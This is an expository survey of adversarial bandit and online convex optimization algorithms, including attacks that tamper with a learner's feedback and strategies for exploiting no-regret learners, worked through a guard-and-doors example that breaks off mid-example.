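$$\hat\ell_t(a_t) = \frac{\ell_t(a_t)}{p_t(a_t) + \gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\eta}{2}.$$

IX stands for implicit exploration, which Neu and three colleagues had introduced a year earlier in *Efficient learning by implicit exploration in bandit problems with side observations*. *Bandits on graphs and structures* (2026) describes it as "merely pretending to explore". The estimates are now slightly too low on average, most of all for actions the learner rarely takes, and none can exceed $1/\gamma$. The estimate for the guard's unlucky visit to door 4 is about 228 instead of 1,000, so the door's probability falls by a factor of about five instead of nearly 900.

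Neu's proof relies on one inequality: with probability at least $1-\delta$, no action's estimated total loss exceeds its true total by more than $\ln(K/\delta)/(2\gamma)$. This limits how much worse a good action can appear than it is. If the designers choose $\delta$ in advance, regret stays below $2\sqrt{2TK\ln(K/\delta)}$. For the guard at 95% confidence, this bound is about 2,060, compared with about 3,750 for Exp3.P. Both bounds hold against adaptive opponents, but they assume the opponent would have made the same moves against a fixed action. Arora and colleagues describe an opponent that copies Exp3's calculations and makes it do far worse than a fixed action would have done.

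A regret bound of 2,060 over 10,000 nights is weak. The value of the game already corresponds to 9,000 losses, so against the worst attacker the bound allows 11,060 losses, more than the number of nights. The bound becomes useful in longer games (over a million nights it is about 0.021 a night) or when the attacker strongly favours one door.

Neu also compared the algorithms in a simulation with ten actions and a million rounds. Eight actions lost half the time and a ninth lost 40% of the time. The tenth lost 60% of the time in the first half of the game and 10% in the second. He ran each algorithm 50 times at each of many parameter settings, from a hundredth to a hundred times the recommended values. Exp3-IX did much better than Exp3.P, and it handled the change halfway through much more reliably than Exp3. In several of his experiments, Exp3-IX took every action roughly $\sqrt T$ times,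 though nothing in the algorithm requires this. Neu left open whether that much exploration is unavoidable.

### Using advice that depends on context

The best fixed door is a modest standard if the attacker's habits depend on the weather or the day of the week. Exp4 competes with a list of $N$ advisers instead, which the literature calls experts. Each night, every adviser names probabilities for the ten doors, using whatever information it has. The algorithm then:

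1. averages the advice, weighting each adviser by its record, and draws a door from the result;
2. estimates the doors' losses as Exp3 does;
3. charges each adviser the average of those estimates under the probabilities it named;
4. updates the advisers' weights.

One night at one door thus gives evidence about every adviser who had an opinion on that door. This is why Exp4's expected regret against the best adviser is at most $\sqrt{2TK\ln N}$, which depends on the number of advisers $N$ only through its logarithm. With one adviser for each of the ten million weekly schedules of doors, the bound over 10,000 nights is about 1,795. If the guard ran Exp3 with the schedules themselves as actions, the bound would be about 1.8 million, which is useless. Neu's estimates also give a bound for Exp4 that holds with high probability.

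Exp4 can respond to the weather without modeling it, as long as some adviser's recommendations depend on the weather. This adaptation is bounded because the designers choose the advisers.

### Doing well when nobody is hostile

Exp3 is designed for the worst case, but most environments are easier. In the *stochastic* setting, each action's losses come from a fixed probability distribution. Let $\Delta_a$ be the gap between action $a$'s average loss and the best action's. Algorithms built for this setting keep regret to the order of $\sum_{a:\Delta_a>0} \ln T/\Delta_a$, which is far below $\sqrt{TK}$ when $T$ is large. But they can do badly when losses don't come from fixed distributions. For example, UCB, which always plays the action with the best optimistic estimate, has regret proportional to $T$ on some predetermined sequences of losses.

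Designers often don't know which setting they are in. Bubeck and Aleksandrs Slivkins proposed a first solution in 2012, an algorithm that assumes random losses, keeps checking that assumption, and switches permanently to a defensive mode if the check fails. Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, found that no switch is necessary. Their algorithm uses the same kind of loss estimates as Exp3 but turns the estimated totals $\hat L(a)$ into probabilities by a different rule:

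$$p_t(a) = \frac{4}{\eta_t^2\,\bigl(\hat L(a) - x\bigr)^2}, \qquad \eta_t = \frac{2}{\sqrt t},$$

where $x$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

A rough calculation shows why this works for random losses. After $t$ rounds, a bad action's estimated total is about $\Delta_a t$ above the best action's, so the formula gives the bad action a probability of about $1/(\Delta_a^2 t)$. Each play of that action adds $\Delta_a$ to the regret on average, which comes to about $\ln T/\Delta_a$ over $T$ rounds, the order the specialised algorithms achieve. Zimmert and Seldin explain that exploring more than this wastes rounds, and that exploring less makes the learner too likely to settle on the wrong action.

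The same algorithm has a pseudo-regret of at most $4\sqrt{KT}+1$ against arbitrary opponents. For ten doors and 10,000 nights that is about 1,266. Exp3's bound is smaller for this guard, even though it includes a logarithmic factor that this one lacks. The algorithm's bound can be much smaller if the attacker picks a door at random each night with fixed probabilities. If door 4 has a 28% chance and each of the others 8%, the bound for random losses over a million nights is about 3,100, while the general bound is about 12,650.

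In simulations with average losses near one half, Tsallis-INF did only slightly worse than Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling is a popular method that plays each action with the probability that it is the best one given the data. Zimmert and Seldin also built an environment where the gaps between actions stay fixed but the overall level of loss shifts over time. In that environment, Thompson sampling's regret grew almost in proportion to $T$, while Tsallis-INF's grew only logarithmically.

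Auer and Chao-Kai Chiang proved in 2016 that no algorithm with the best possible pseudo-regret for random losses can also have the best possible high-probability bound against adversarial losses or the best possible expected regret against adaptive opponents. Tsallis-INF avoids this conflict because its guarantee is for pseudo-regret, the measure that the attacker who noted the guard's first door could make meaningless. Some of the protection against an adaptive attacker therefore requires accepting worse pseudo-regret when losses are random.

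Recent work has mostly extended the combined guarantee to new settings. *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Proof for Tsallis-INF without Fenchel Conjugates* (2025) gives a new proof of the original result, and *Last-Iterate Analyses of FTRL with the 1/2-Tsallis Entropy in Stochastic Bandits* (2025) studies how good the learner's final probabilities are, rather than its total loss. *Adapting to Stochastic and Adversarial Losses in Episodic MDPs* (2025) covers learners that make a series of linked decisions and see only the total loss at the end. *Near-Optimal Regret for Distributed Adversarial Bandits* (2026) covers several learners that share what they know by exchanging messages with their neighbours in a network.

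The most useful extension for the guard is *Achieving Minimax-Optimal First-Order and Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret Simultaneously in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026). Its algorithm keeps the logarithmic regret for random losses, and its main regret term in the adversarial case is of order $\sqrt{KL^*}$, where $L^*$ is the best action's total loss. If the attacker chooses a door other than his favourite on only 100 nights, $\sqrt{KL^*}$ is about 32, a tenth of $\sqrt{KT}$. The paper leaves high-probability guarantees to future work.

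### When someone alters the feedback

All these guarantees concern the losses that the learner observes. The opponent may choose any losses, but the learner must see the true loss of the action it took. In *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, Ma and Zhou (2023) asked what happens if a third party alters that loss before the learner sees it.

In each round, the tamperer sees the learner's action and its loss, and can change the loss before the learner sees it, as long as the new value is between 0 and 1. He knows how fast the learner's regret can grow, but not which algorithm it runs or what the losses will be. He wants to make the learner choose one particular action, such as recommending his product, while changing the losses as little as possible.

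Ma and Zhou prove that an attacker who alters the losses the learner observes can make any no-regret bandit algorithm choose a target action in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds, while the average alteration per round tends to zero. For a learner whose regret grows like $\sqrt T$, the total alteration is of order $\sqrt T$ if the target's true loss always stays below the maximum by a fixed margin, and at most of order $T^{3/4}$ in general. They also show that any attack that works without knowing the algorithm needs a total alteration of at least order $\sqrt T$.

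The attack depends on the learner's regret guarantee, which still holds here. If the target action is clearly the best one in the altered record, a learner with low regret on that record has to play it almost all the time. The total alteration stays small because changes are needed mainly when the learner strays from the target, which it does less and less. A learner with a better regret rate is therefore easier to steer. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2018) had already found this pattern for random losses, where algorithms with logarithmic regret can be misled by a total alteration that also grows logarithmically.

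Suppose the guard learns each night's result from a log that the attacker's accomplice can edit. The accomplice can get him to stay at door 7, which nobody ever attacks, and leave the other nine doors unguarded. The guard's regret, as calculated from the log, stays low throughout. Randomizing doesn't protect him, because the accomplice doesn't need to predict where he will be.

Ma and Zhou tested this with two actions over a million rounds. In the easier case, the target action always lost 0.5 and the other action lost nothing. In the harder case, the target always lost 1. Without tampering, Exp3 chose the target in 1.5% of rounds in the easier case and 0.8% in the harder one. They also tested ExpRb, a version of Exp3 that Yang and colleagues designed in 2020 to withstand corruption of the losses up to a fixed total, called the budget, set in advance.

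| Learner | Easier case: rounds on target | Average alteration | Harder case: rounds on target | Average alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exp3 | 98.5% | 0.01 | 92.4% | 0.11 |
| ExpRb, budget 1,000 | 98.3% | 0.02 | 89.7% | 0.14 |
| ExpRb, budget about 16,000 | 89.7% | 0.10 | 66.5% | 0.36 |
| ExpRb, budget about 250,000 | 63.2% | 0.37 | 50.7% | 0.51 |

In the harder case, Exp3 suffered a true loss of 1 in more than 900,000 rounds when it could have lost nothing.

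ExpRb makes tampering harder, but its regret bound grows with the amount of tampering it is designed to withstand. The bound contains a term of order $K\Phi\ln T$, where $\Phi$ is the assumed tampering budget, so it keeps roughly the normal $\sqrt T$ rate only if $\Phi$ is no larger than about $\sqrt T$. The experiments don't contradict the bound, since the total alteration exceeded the assumed budget in every row. They show that little protection remains once the budget is exceeded, and a real tamperer has no reason to stay within it.

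Tsallis-INF tolerates some corruption without needing to know the amount in advance. If the losses are basically random and someone alters them by a total of $C$, its regret on the altered losses grows only like $\sqrt C$ for large $C$. Its regret on the original losses can be up to $2C$ higher. This protects well against occasional fraud or faulty sensors, but it assumes that most of the data is uncorrupted and that one action is clearly the best.

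An attacker can steer a learner even when its regret and true losses both stay low. Ma and Zhou give the example of two products that users like equally. If one seller gets the system to recommend only his product, the click rate doesn't fall, so the system has no regret, and an algorithm designed to keep regret low has nothing to correct. Defending a learner against this kind of steering was an open problem when they wrote in 2023. The guard can't check the log against the doors as part of his task, so whoever designs the system has to secure the feedback separately.

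## Continuous decisions and opponents who change tactics

The guard chooses one door, but many decisions involve choosing amounts. Suppose the building's owner divides a nightly security budget among the ten doors. If door $i$ receives the share $x_i$, an attack there succeeds with probability $(1-x_i)^2$, which is the owner's loss that night. She may choose any ten nonnegative shares that add up to 1, so she has infinitely many options rather than a finite list.

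*Online convex optimization* deals with decisions like this. *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent* (Zinkevich, 2003) introduced it with examples such as factories and farms, which commit to producing goods before anyone knows their value. The theory requires the possible decisions to form a *convex set*, so that every weighted average of two allowed decisions is also allowed. It also requires each loss to be a *convex function*, so that the loss of an averaged decision is never more than the average of the two losses. The owner's problem meets both requirements. Its loss is convex because spending on a door has diminishing returns, with the first tenth of the budget cutting the risk there by 19 percentage points and the last tenth by only one.

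### Online gradient descent

Zinkevich's algorithm needs the *gradient* of each loss, the vector of its slopes, which points in the direction where the loss rises fastest. Each round goes as follows:

1. Play the current decision $x_t$.
2. Observe the loss function $f_t$ and compute its gradient $g_t$ at $x_t$.
3. Take a step of size $\eta$ against the gradient, to $y_{t+1} = x_t - \eta g_t$.
4. If $y_{t+1}$ lies outside the convex set, move to the nearest point inside. The result is $x_{t+1}$.

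Let $D$ be the largest distance between two points of the set and $G$ the largest length a gradient can have. The proof follows the distance between the learner's decision and any fixed comparator $u$. Moving to the nearest point of a convex set never takes the learner further from a point inside it, so

$$\|x_{t+1}-u\|^2 \;\le\; \|x_t - \eta g_t - u\|^2 \;=\; \|x_t-u\|^2 - 2\eta\, g_t\cdot(x_t-u) + \eta^2\|g_t\|^2.$$

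Rearranging gives

$$g_t\cdot(x_t-u) \;\le\; \frac{\|x_t-u\|^2-\|x_{t+1}-u\|^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta G^2}{2}.$$

A convex function never dips below its tangent, so the left side is at least $f_t(x_t)-f_t(u)$, the learner's regret for the round. Whenever the learner does much worse than $u$, it therefore also moves closer to $u$. When we add up all the rounds, the distances cancel except for the first and last, and the first is at most $D^2$. Hence

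$$\sum_{t=1}^T \bigl(f_t(x_t)-f_t(u)\bigr) \;\le\; \frac{D^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta G^2T}{2} \;=\; DG\sqrt T \quad\text{at}\quad \eta=\frac{D}{G\sqrt T}.$$

Elad Hazan's textbook, *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019), instead uses steps that shrink over time, so $T$ need not be known, but the bound is 50% larger.

In the owner's problem $D=\sqrt2$ and $G=2$, so over 10,000 nights the step size is about 0.0071. She starts with a tenth of the budget on each door. If the attacker tries door 4, her loss is 0.81 and the gradient is $-1.8$ for door 4 and 0 for the others. The step adds 0.0127 to door 4, which puts her over budget, so she subtracts 0.0013 from every door to reach the nearest split that fits the budget. Door 4 ends up with 0.1115 and each of the others with 0.0987.

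Her regret against any fixed split is at most 283 over the 10,000 nights, or 0.028 a night. If the attacker goes to door 4 on half the nights and door 7 on the other half, the best fixed split divides the budget equally between them and loses 2,500, so she loses at most 2,783. Putting the whole budget on either door would have lost 5,000. She doesn't need to randomize, even if the attacker inspects the doors before he chooses, because the proof holds for losses chosen after $x_t$.

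Hazan's textbook also proves that no algorithm can guarantee regret of lower order than $DG\sqrt T$ in the worst case, even if the losses come from a fixed probability distribution. Losses with enough curvature allow regret of order $\ln T$. One sufficient kind of curvature is *exp-concavity*, which means that $e^{-\alpha f}$ is concave for some $\alpha>0$. For such losses, an algorithm called online Newton step has regret of at most $5(1/\alpha+GD)\,d\ln T$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. The owner's losses are exp-concave with $\alpha=1/2$, but over 10,000 nights this bound is about 2,200, compared with 283 for the bound that grows as $\sqrt T$. The logarithmic bound is smaller only in games longer than about 1.5 million nights.

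### Multiplicative weights as a special case

The guard's problem is convex too if we treat his ten probabilities as the decision, because his expected loss is a linear function of them. Gradient descent and Hedge, the multiplicative weights algorithm, are then two answers to the same problem. Both belong to a family called *follow the regularized leader*, which chooses

$$x_{t+1} = \arg\min_x\Bigl[\eta\sum_{s\le t} g_s\cdot x + R(x)\Bigr].$$

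Minimizing the sum alone would make the learner choose whatever has done best so far, and an alternating attacker defeats that rule. The *regularizer* $R$ keeps the learner from jumping by penalizing extreme decisions. *Mirror descent*, a closely related method, instead penalizes distance from the last decision. It minimizes $\eta\, g_t\cdot x + B(x,x_t)$, where $B$ is a measure of distance derived from $R$. If $B$ is half the squared ordinary distance, the minimizer is exactly the point reached by the gradient step followed by the move back into the set.

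Hedge comes from the regularizer $R(p)=\sum_a p(a)\ln p(a)$, the negative entropy. With total losses $L(a)$, the derivative of the penalized sum with respect to $p(a)$ is $\eta L(a)+\ln p(a)+1$. At the minimum this derivative must be equal for all actions, since otherwise shifting a little probability from one action to another would lower the sum. So $\ln p(a)$ is a constant minus $\eta L(a)$, and $p(a)$ is proportional to $e^{-\eta L(a)}$. *Lectures on optimization* (2026) derives the same algorithm through mirror descent. The regularizer $-4\sum_a\sqrt{p(a)}$ produces the probabilities of Tsallis-INF, the bandit algorithm that does well against both random and adversarial losses.

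The choice of regularizer affects the bound. For a list of $K$ actions, Hazan's *Lecture Notes* (2019) give regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$ for gradient descent and $\sqrt{T\ln K}$ for Hedge. With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, the bounds are about 447 and 107. Gradient descent has a smaller bound in the door game, where each night's loss depends on the probability of a single door. The gradients have length 1, so the bound over the same number of rounds is 141 for any number of doors. Designers can also tailor the distance to the problem, as *Online Learning with Low Rank Experts* (2016) does with a distance defined by a matrix. They rarely need a new proof, since *A Survey of Algorithms and Analysis for Adaptive Online Learning* (2014) covers the whole family with one modular analysis.

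### Losses that are not convex, and the cost of computing

The gradient descent proof uses convexity only once, to bound the regret using the slope of the loss. If the losses aren't convex, the guarantee can fail completely. Suppose a door is secure if it receives at least half the budget and wide open otherwise. Starting from an even split, small changes leave every door open, so the slope is zero and gradient descent never moves. An attacker who always tries door 4 gets in on all 10,000 nights, while a fixed split with half the budget on door 4 would have stopped him every time.

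One remedy is to list many possible splits and run Hedge on the list. There are about 4.3 trillion ways to divide a budget among ten doors in whole percentages. Hedge's regret bound for a list that long is only about 381 over 10,000 nights, but the owner would have to update 4.3 trillion weights every morning.

Two other remedies don't need the list. The learner can use a solver for the *offline* problem, a program that finds the best decision for a given record of losses. Playing the solver's answer directly would be following the leader again, so the usual method first adds random noise to the record. Alternatively, designers can settle for a much weaker regret guarantee, that no small change to the decision would have reduced recent losses. Gradients alone are often enough to achieve this. In the threshold example, the even split meets this condition even though it loses every night.

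A solver doesn't remove the computing problem either. Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, studied a learner that can find the best of $N$ actions so far in a single step. They gave an algorithm whose average regret vanishes after a total computing time of about $\sqrt N$, compared with about $N$ without the solver, and proved that no algorithm can do better in general, apart from logarithmic factors. For the owner's list this means about two million steps instead of 4.3 trillion. When data come from a fixed source, as in ordinary statistical learning, the same solver reduces the time to about $\ln N$. So a learner may need exponentially more computation against an opponent who can choose the losses freely, even if the regret bound hardly changes.

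*Online Estimation via Offline Estimation* (2024) points out that Hazan and Koren's lower bound mainly counts calls to the solver. In their construction, just reading one of the solver's answers takes exponential time, so the result implies little about running time on problems with short answers. Designers can also exploit structure in many large lists, such as the weekly schedules that seven small copies of Hedge can handle. Where the lower bound applies, it applies to every algorithm with the same solver, so broader goals would not help a system avoid it.

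### Fixed Share

So far the comparator has been a single decision, which is a weak standard if the attacker changes tactics. Suppose he tries door 1 for 1,000 nights, door 2 for the next 1,000, and so on through all ten doors. A guard who always watches the same door loses on 9,000 of the 10,000 nights, so any guard who loses on 9,000 nights has zero regret.

A guard using Hedge expects about 9,000 losses, as many as if he had picked a door at random each night, while a guard who switched doors nine times at the right moments would have lost none. After the first 1,000 nights, door 1 has had 1,000 more attacks than any other door, and door 2 catches up only as its own turn ends. The guard therefore spends nearly every phase watching doors the attacker has finished with.

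Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, proposed an algorithm for this problem called Fixed Share. It still keeps only one weight per action and adds one operation to Hedge. After the usual update has produced probabilities $v_{t+1}(a)$, the learner takes a small fraction $\alpha$ of the total and spreads it evenly over all $K$ actions:

$$p_{t+1}(a) = (1-\alpha)\,v_{t+1}(a)+\frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

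No action's probability can now fall below $\alpha/K$, so a door that nobody has attacked for years can recover within weeks. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) notes the two extremes: with $\alpha=0$ the learner never shares, which is Hedge, and with $\alpha=1$ it ignores the record altogether, like the guard with the die. (In Herbster and Warmuth's original version, an action doesn't receive any of its own share back, which changes the bound slightly.)

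Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, proved a bound with explicit constants. Against any sequence of actions that switches $S$ times, expected regret is at most

$$\frac1\eta\Bigl[\ln K + S\ln\frac K\alpha + (T-1-S)\ln\frac1{1-\alpha}\Bigr]+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The first term is the start-up regret from Hedge. Each switch adds $\ln(K/\alpha)$ because the learner has to bring an action back up from the minimum probability, and each round without a switch adds a little because the learner redistributes some weight. The best $\alpha$ is $S/(T-1)$, the comparator's actual rate of switching.

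With ten doors, 10,000 nights and nine switches, $\alpha$ is about 0.0009 and the bracket is 95.1. The best learning rate is 0.276, six times Hedge's, and the bound is about 690, or 0.07 a night. Against this attacker, the guard expects to lose a little under 300 nights, mostly in the four weeks or so after each switch.

Preparing for change has a price. If the attacker turns out never to switch, the same settings only guarantee a regret of 386, compared with 107 for Hedge. The bound also rises with the number of switches, even if the designers tune the algorithm for each number:

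| Switches in 10,000 nights | Regret bound | Per night |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 107 | 0.01 |
| 9 | 690 | 0.07 |
| 99 | 1,982 | 0.20 |
| 999 | 5,268 | 0.53 |

At about 4,100 switches the bound passes 9,000, which the guard with the die can guarantee without learning anything.

### Why nobody can match a comparator that changes every round

Better algorithms can't remove this growth. *Online Convex Optimisation* (Pasteris, Hicks and colleagues, 2024) considers a comparator that stays fixed within each segment of the game but may change between segments. It shows that for any learner, some sequence of losses forces a regret of at least order $\sum_k\sqrt{\Lambda_k}$, where $\Lambda_k$ is the length of segment $k$. In the proof, the opponent plays the worst case for an ordinary game in each segment separately, so nothing the learner finds out in one segment helps in the next.

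This is the familiar $\sqrt T$ with a single segment, $\sqrt{mT}$ with $m$ equal segments, and proportional to $T$ if every round is its own segment. Average regret against a comparator that may change every round therefore can't tend to zero. The attacker who picks a door at random each night is the simplest example.

This limit applies to any learner that must decide from past losses alone, whatever its goals. A learner with better evidence could avoid it. A system could get that evidence by following the attacker home, but a guard could also get it from a street camera his designers gave him, while still working within his task.

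Fixed Share needs an estimate of $S$ in advance and uses a single sharing rate for the whole game. Pasteris and colleagues' own algorithm, RESET, has neither limitation. It runs copies of a basic algorithm such as Hedge that restart every 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, and blends their decisions one level at a time, giving more weight to whichever has done better. Pasteris and colleagues prove that its regret is of order $\sum_k\sqrt{\Lambda_k}$ for every division into segments at once, which matches the lower bound. This is a large improvement if the changes come in a burst. If the attacker makes all nine switches in the first 100 nights, the sum is about 129, compared with 316 when he spaces them evenly.

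The theorem has large constants. Applied to Hedge, it gives the guard with ten equal phases a bound of about 5,500, eight times the bound for a well-tuned Fixed Share. RESET's advantage, a factor of about $\sqrt{\ln T}$, is far too small to offset these constants in any game the guard will play.

### Adaptive regret and dynamic regret

A comparator with a limited number of switches is one way to describe a changing opponent. *Adaptive regret*, also called interval regret, looks at every stretch of the game separately. For stretches of at most $\tau$ rounds, it is the largest value of

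$$\sum_{t=r}^{s}\bar\ell_t-\min_a\sum_{t=r}^{s}\ell_t(a)$$

over all starting points $r$ and end points $s$, where $\bar\ell_t$ is again the learner's expected loss. A low value means that the learner had no long bad period that a good average elsewhere could hide. Hedge fails this test in the ten-phase example, since its regret on the second 1,000 nights alone is about 984. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that Fixed Share, tuned for stretches of length $\tau$, keeps adaptive regret to at most $\sqrt{(\tau/2)\ln(eK\tau)}$. For 1,000 nights and ten doors this is about 71.

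A bound on adaptive regret also limits regret against a switching comparator, because we can add up the bounds for the stretches between switches. *Tracking a Small Set of Experts in Online Convex Optimization* (2026) derives its standard switching bounds this way. In the door game, bounds of about 71 on each of ten stretches add up to about 714, close to the 690 from the direct bound.

*Dynamic regret* allows the comparator to be any sequence of decisions $u_1,\dots,u_T$, which suits an opponent who drifts instead of jumping:

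$$\sum_{t=1}^T f_t(x_t)-\sum_{t=1}^T f_t(u_t).$$

The bounds depend on the *path length* $P_T=\sum_{t\ge2}\|u_t-u_{t-1}\|$, the total distance the comparator travels. *Robust and learning-augmented algorithms for degradation-aware battery optimization* (2026) gives a version of the standard result, in which gradient descent with the best step size has dynamic regret of at most $DG\sqrt{5(1+P_T)T}$ when $D$ is at least 1. If the owner competes with a plan that moves her whole budget to a new door nine times, the path length is about 12.7 and the bound is about 2,340, or 0.23 a night. If the plan moves the budget every night, the path length is about 14,000 and the bound is larger than the number of nights.

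The best step size depends on the path length, which nobody knows beforehand. Zhang, Lu and Zhou solved this in 2018 with an algorithm called Ader, which runs gradient descent with many step sizes in parallel and uses Hedge to combine the outputs. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{T(1+P_T)}$ for every comparator at once, the best possible for general convex losses.

All these measures hold the opponent's actual moves fixed, so they describe an attacker less well when he responds to the guard than when he changes tactics on his own schedule.

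### Results from 2025 and 2026

*On the Relation Between Interval Regret and Dynamic Regret* (Wang, Zhao and Zhou, 2026) shows that low adaptive regret does not in general guarantee low dynamic regret, contrary to what researchers had often assumed and to a remark in Hazan's textbook. The counterexample uses linear losses on a round ball and a sequence of decisions that has the best possible adaptive regret on every stretch, but dynamic regret of order $P_T^{2/5}T^{3/5}$ instead of $\sqrt{P_TT}$. For a path length of 10 and 10,000 rounds, that is 631 instead of 316, ignoring constants. The gap arises because regret adds up over many short stretches, while a single decision can't follow a moving comparator well over a long one.

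This problem doesn't affect the guard, because the implication holds for linear losses when the decisions are probabilities over a list, as Luo and Schapire showed. Wang, Zhao and Zhou extend this result to other sets with flat sides. For round sets, they provide a wrapper that turns an algorithm with good adaptive regret into one with good dynamic regret.

Most other recent work concerns curved losses. For these, Baby and Wang (2021) gave an intricate proof that dynamic regret can be of order $T^{1/3}P_T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic and dimension factors. *From Switching to Dynamic Regret* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a much simpler proof that starts from algorithms for switching comparators. On curved losses, each switch adds only a logarithmic amount to the regret of such algorithms. A comparator that drifts over a path of length $P_T$ can be approximated to within $\varepsilon$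 by one that jumps about $P_T/\varepsilon$ times. If the approximation adds an error of $\varepsilon$ in every round, the total regret is about $P_T/\varepsilon+T\varepsilon$, which is of order $\sqrt{P_TT}$ at the best choice of $\varepsilon$.

They improve the bound by letting the shadow jump at random, so that its average position in each round is exactly the comparator's. Errors in opposite directions then cancel, leaving an error of order $\varepsilon^2$ per round. The total becomes $P_T/\varepsilon+T\varepsilon^2$, and choosing $\varepsilon=(P_T/T)^{1/3}$ gives $T^{1/3}P_T^{2/3}$. For a path length of 10 and 10,000 rounds, this is 100 instead of 316, ignoring constants and logarithms. The random shadow is used only in the proof, so the learner never has to compute it.

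For exp-concave losses, recent work has reduced the bound's dependence on the dimension $d$. A 2025 algorithm by Zhang, Zhao and Sugiyama had a factor of $d$ and required heavy computation. Both of the 2026 papers above reduced the factor to $d^{2/3}$ with efficient algorithms. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a factor of $d^{1/3}$ and a matching lower bound for long games in *Dimension-Optimal Dynamic Regret in Exp-Concave Online Learning*. For ten dimensions, this lowers the factor from 4.6 to 2.2. Their lower bound uses losses that depend on one coordinate at a time, much as an attack on door 4 gives the owner no information about door 7. It becomes proportional to $T$ once the comparator may move freely.

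This last result needs more checking than the others. An automated research system built on GPT-5.6 Sol did nearly all of the work. Li and colleagues reviewed the mathematics and take responsibility for it, but they don't plan to submit the paper to a journal or conference.

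## Opponents who exploit the learning rule, and the swap-regret remedy

An attacker gains very little from knowing the guard's algorithm, because the door game is zero-sum and the regret bound limits the guard's losses. The learner has no such protection in general-sum games, where an opponent can steer it into choices that leave it with no external regret but may profit the opponent greatly.

### Mean-based learners and the Stackelberg value

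Steering works because most standard no-regret algorithms favour whichever action has done best so far. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) defines this tendency formally. In a game of $T$ rounds, a learner is $\gamma$-mean-based, for some small number $\gamma$, if it plays an action with probability at most $\gamma$ whenever that action's total payoff so far is more than $\gamma T$ below the best action's total. A *mean-based learner* is one whose $\gamma$ shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. Hedge is mean-based, as are the usual versions of Exp3 and follow-the-perturbed-leader, which adds random noise to the payoff totals and plays the action with the highest result.

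The guard who runs Hedge for 10,000 nights has a $\gamma$ of about 0.011. Once a door is 110 attacks behind the most-attacked door, he watches it with probability below 0.009. His choices are unpredictable while the attack counts are close, but an opponent who keeps one door clearly ahead can predict them almost exactly.

We need to know what an opponent could earn without trickery to tell whether he is exploiting the learner. The usual benchmark is the *Stackelberg value*, the best average payoff he can get by committing publicly to a randomized strategy, if the learner then plays its best response and breaks ties in his favour. In a zero-sum game, this is the value of the game.

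Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that an opponent can earn almost the Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret learner, which is the most he could get by committing to a strategy first. They assume that the learner has no action that some mixture of its other actions always matches or beats. The opponent plays his commitment strategy every round, adjusted slightly so that the response he wants is strictly the learner's best. Any other response then adds a fixed amount to the learner's regret each time, so a no-regret learner can choose it in only a vanishing fraction of rounds. The opponent doesn't have to announce his strategy or know which algorithm he faces. This result leaves open whether he can earn more than the Stackelberg value.

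### Selling to a buyer who learns

Braverman and colleagues answered this for a single seller and a single buyer. In every round the seller offers one item, and the buyer's value for it is drawn anew from a fixed distribution that both know. The buyer chooses bids with a no-regret algorithm, running a separate copy for each possible value. The seller decides what each bid wins and how much the buyer pays. The seller could post the best fixed price in every round, which is optimal against a fully rational buyer in a single sale.

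Suppose the item is worth 1/4 to the buyer in half of the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter of them and 1 in the remaining quarter. Over 10,000 rounds, the best fixed price earns the seller about 2,500. But suppose he offers a choice between bidding 0, which wins nothing, and bidding 1, which always wins the item. For the first 5,000 rounds the item is free to anyone who bids 1, and for the last 5,000 it costs 1. A mean-based buyer then behaves as follows:

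- When the value is 1, the buyer bids 1 throughout, since the price never exceeds the value.
- When the value is 1/2, bidding 1 gains 1/2 a time in the first half and loses 1/2 a time in the second. The total stays positive until the last round, so the buyer keeps bidding 1.
- When the value is 1/4, bidding 1 gains 1/4 a time and then loses 3/4 a time. The early gains last for another 1,667 rounds or so, after which the buyer bids 0.

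The seller collects 1 in each of those 1,667 rounds and in half of the remaining 3,333, or about 3,333 in total. The buyer overpays in thousands of rounds but has no regret, because the gains and losses cancel at a value of 1/2 or 1/4, and never bidding would also have earned nothing.

Braverman and colleagues prove that a more elaborate schedule of free and overpriced periods gives the seller nearly the whole surplus, which is the item's full value to the buyer. In this example, the seller would get almost 5,000. The seller can fix the schedule before the first round, and the same schedule works for every distribution of values. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (2023) extends full extraction to several mean-based buyers.

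The scheme depends on luring the buyer into bids above the item's value. A buyer who never considers such bids is harder to exploit, but the seller can still beat the best fixed price with a minimum bid that falls over time, earning about 2,917 in the example. How much this matters in practice depends on whether real bidders behave like these algorithms. Braverman and colleagues cite a study of Bing advertising auctions in which most bidders' behaviour was largely consistent with no-regret learning.

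They also found that the seller can earn essentially no more than the best fixed price would bring if the buyer's algorithm also has no regret towards the bids it would have made at each lower value. A buyer with a value of 1/2, for example, would have done better to copy what it did at a value of 1/4, which was to stop bidding after round 6,667. This defence still only requires the buyer to choose bids and update weights.

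### A game with three actions

Deng and colleagues showed that the same kind of exploitation works without auctions or private values. In their game, the opponent chooses a row and the learner chooses a column. Each cell of the table lists the opponent's payoff first, then the learner's.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

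(In the paper, the small payoff of 0.1 is a quantity that shrinks as the game gets longer.)

The opponent's only good outcome is Bottom against Right. If he commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner answers with Mid and he loses 2 a round. If he commits to playing Bottom half the time or less, he gets at most 0 on average against Right, exactly 0 against Left and −2 against Mid. His Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

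Now suppose the game lasts 10,000 rounds and the learner always plays the current leader. The opponent plays Top for 5,000 rounds and then Bottom for 5,000. Ignoring ties, this is what happens:

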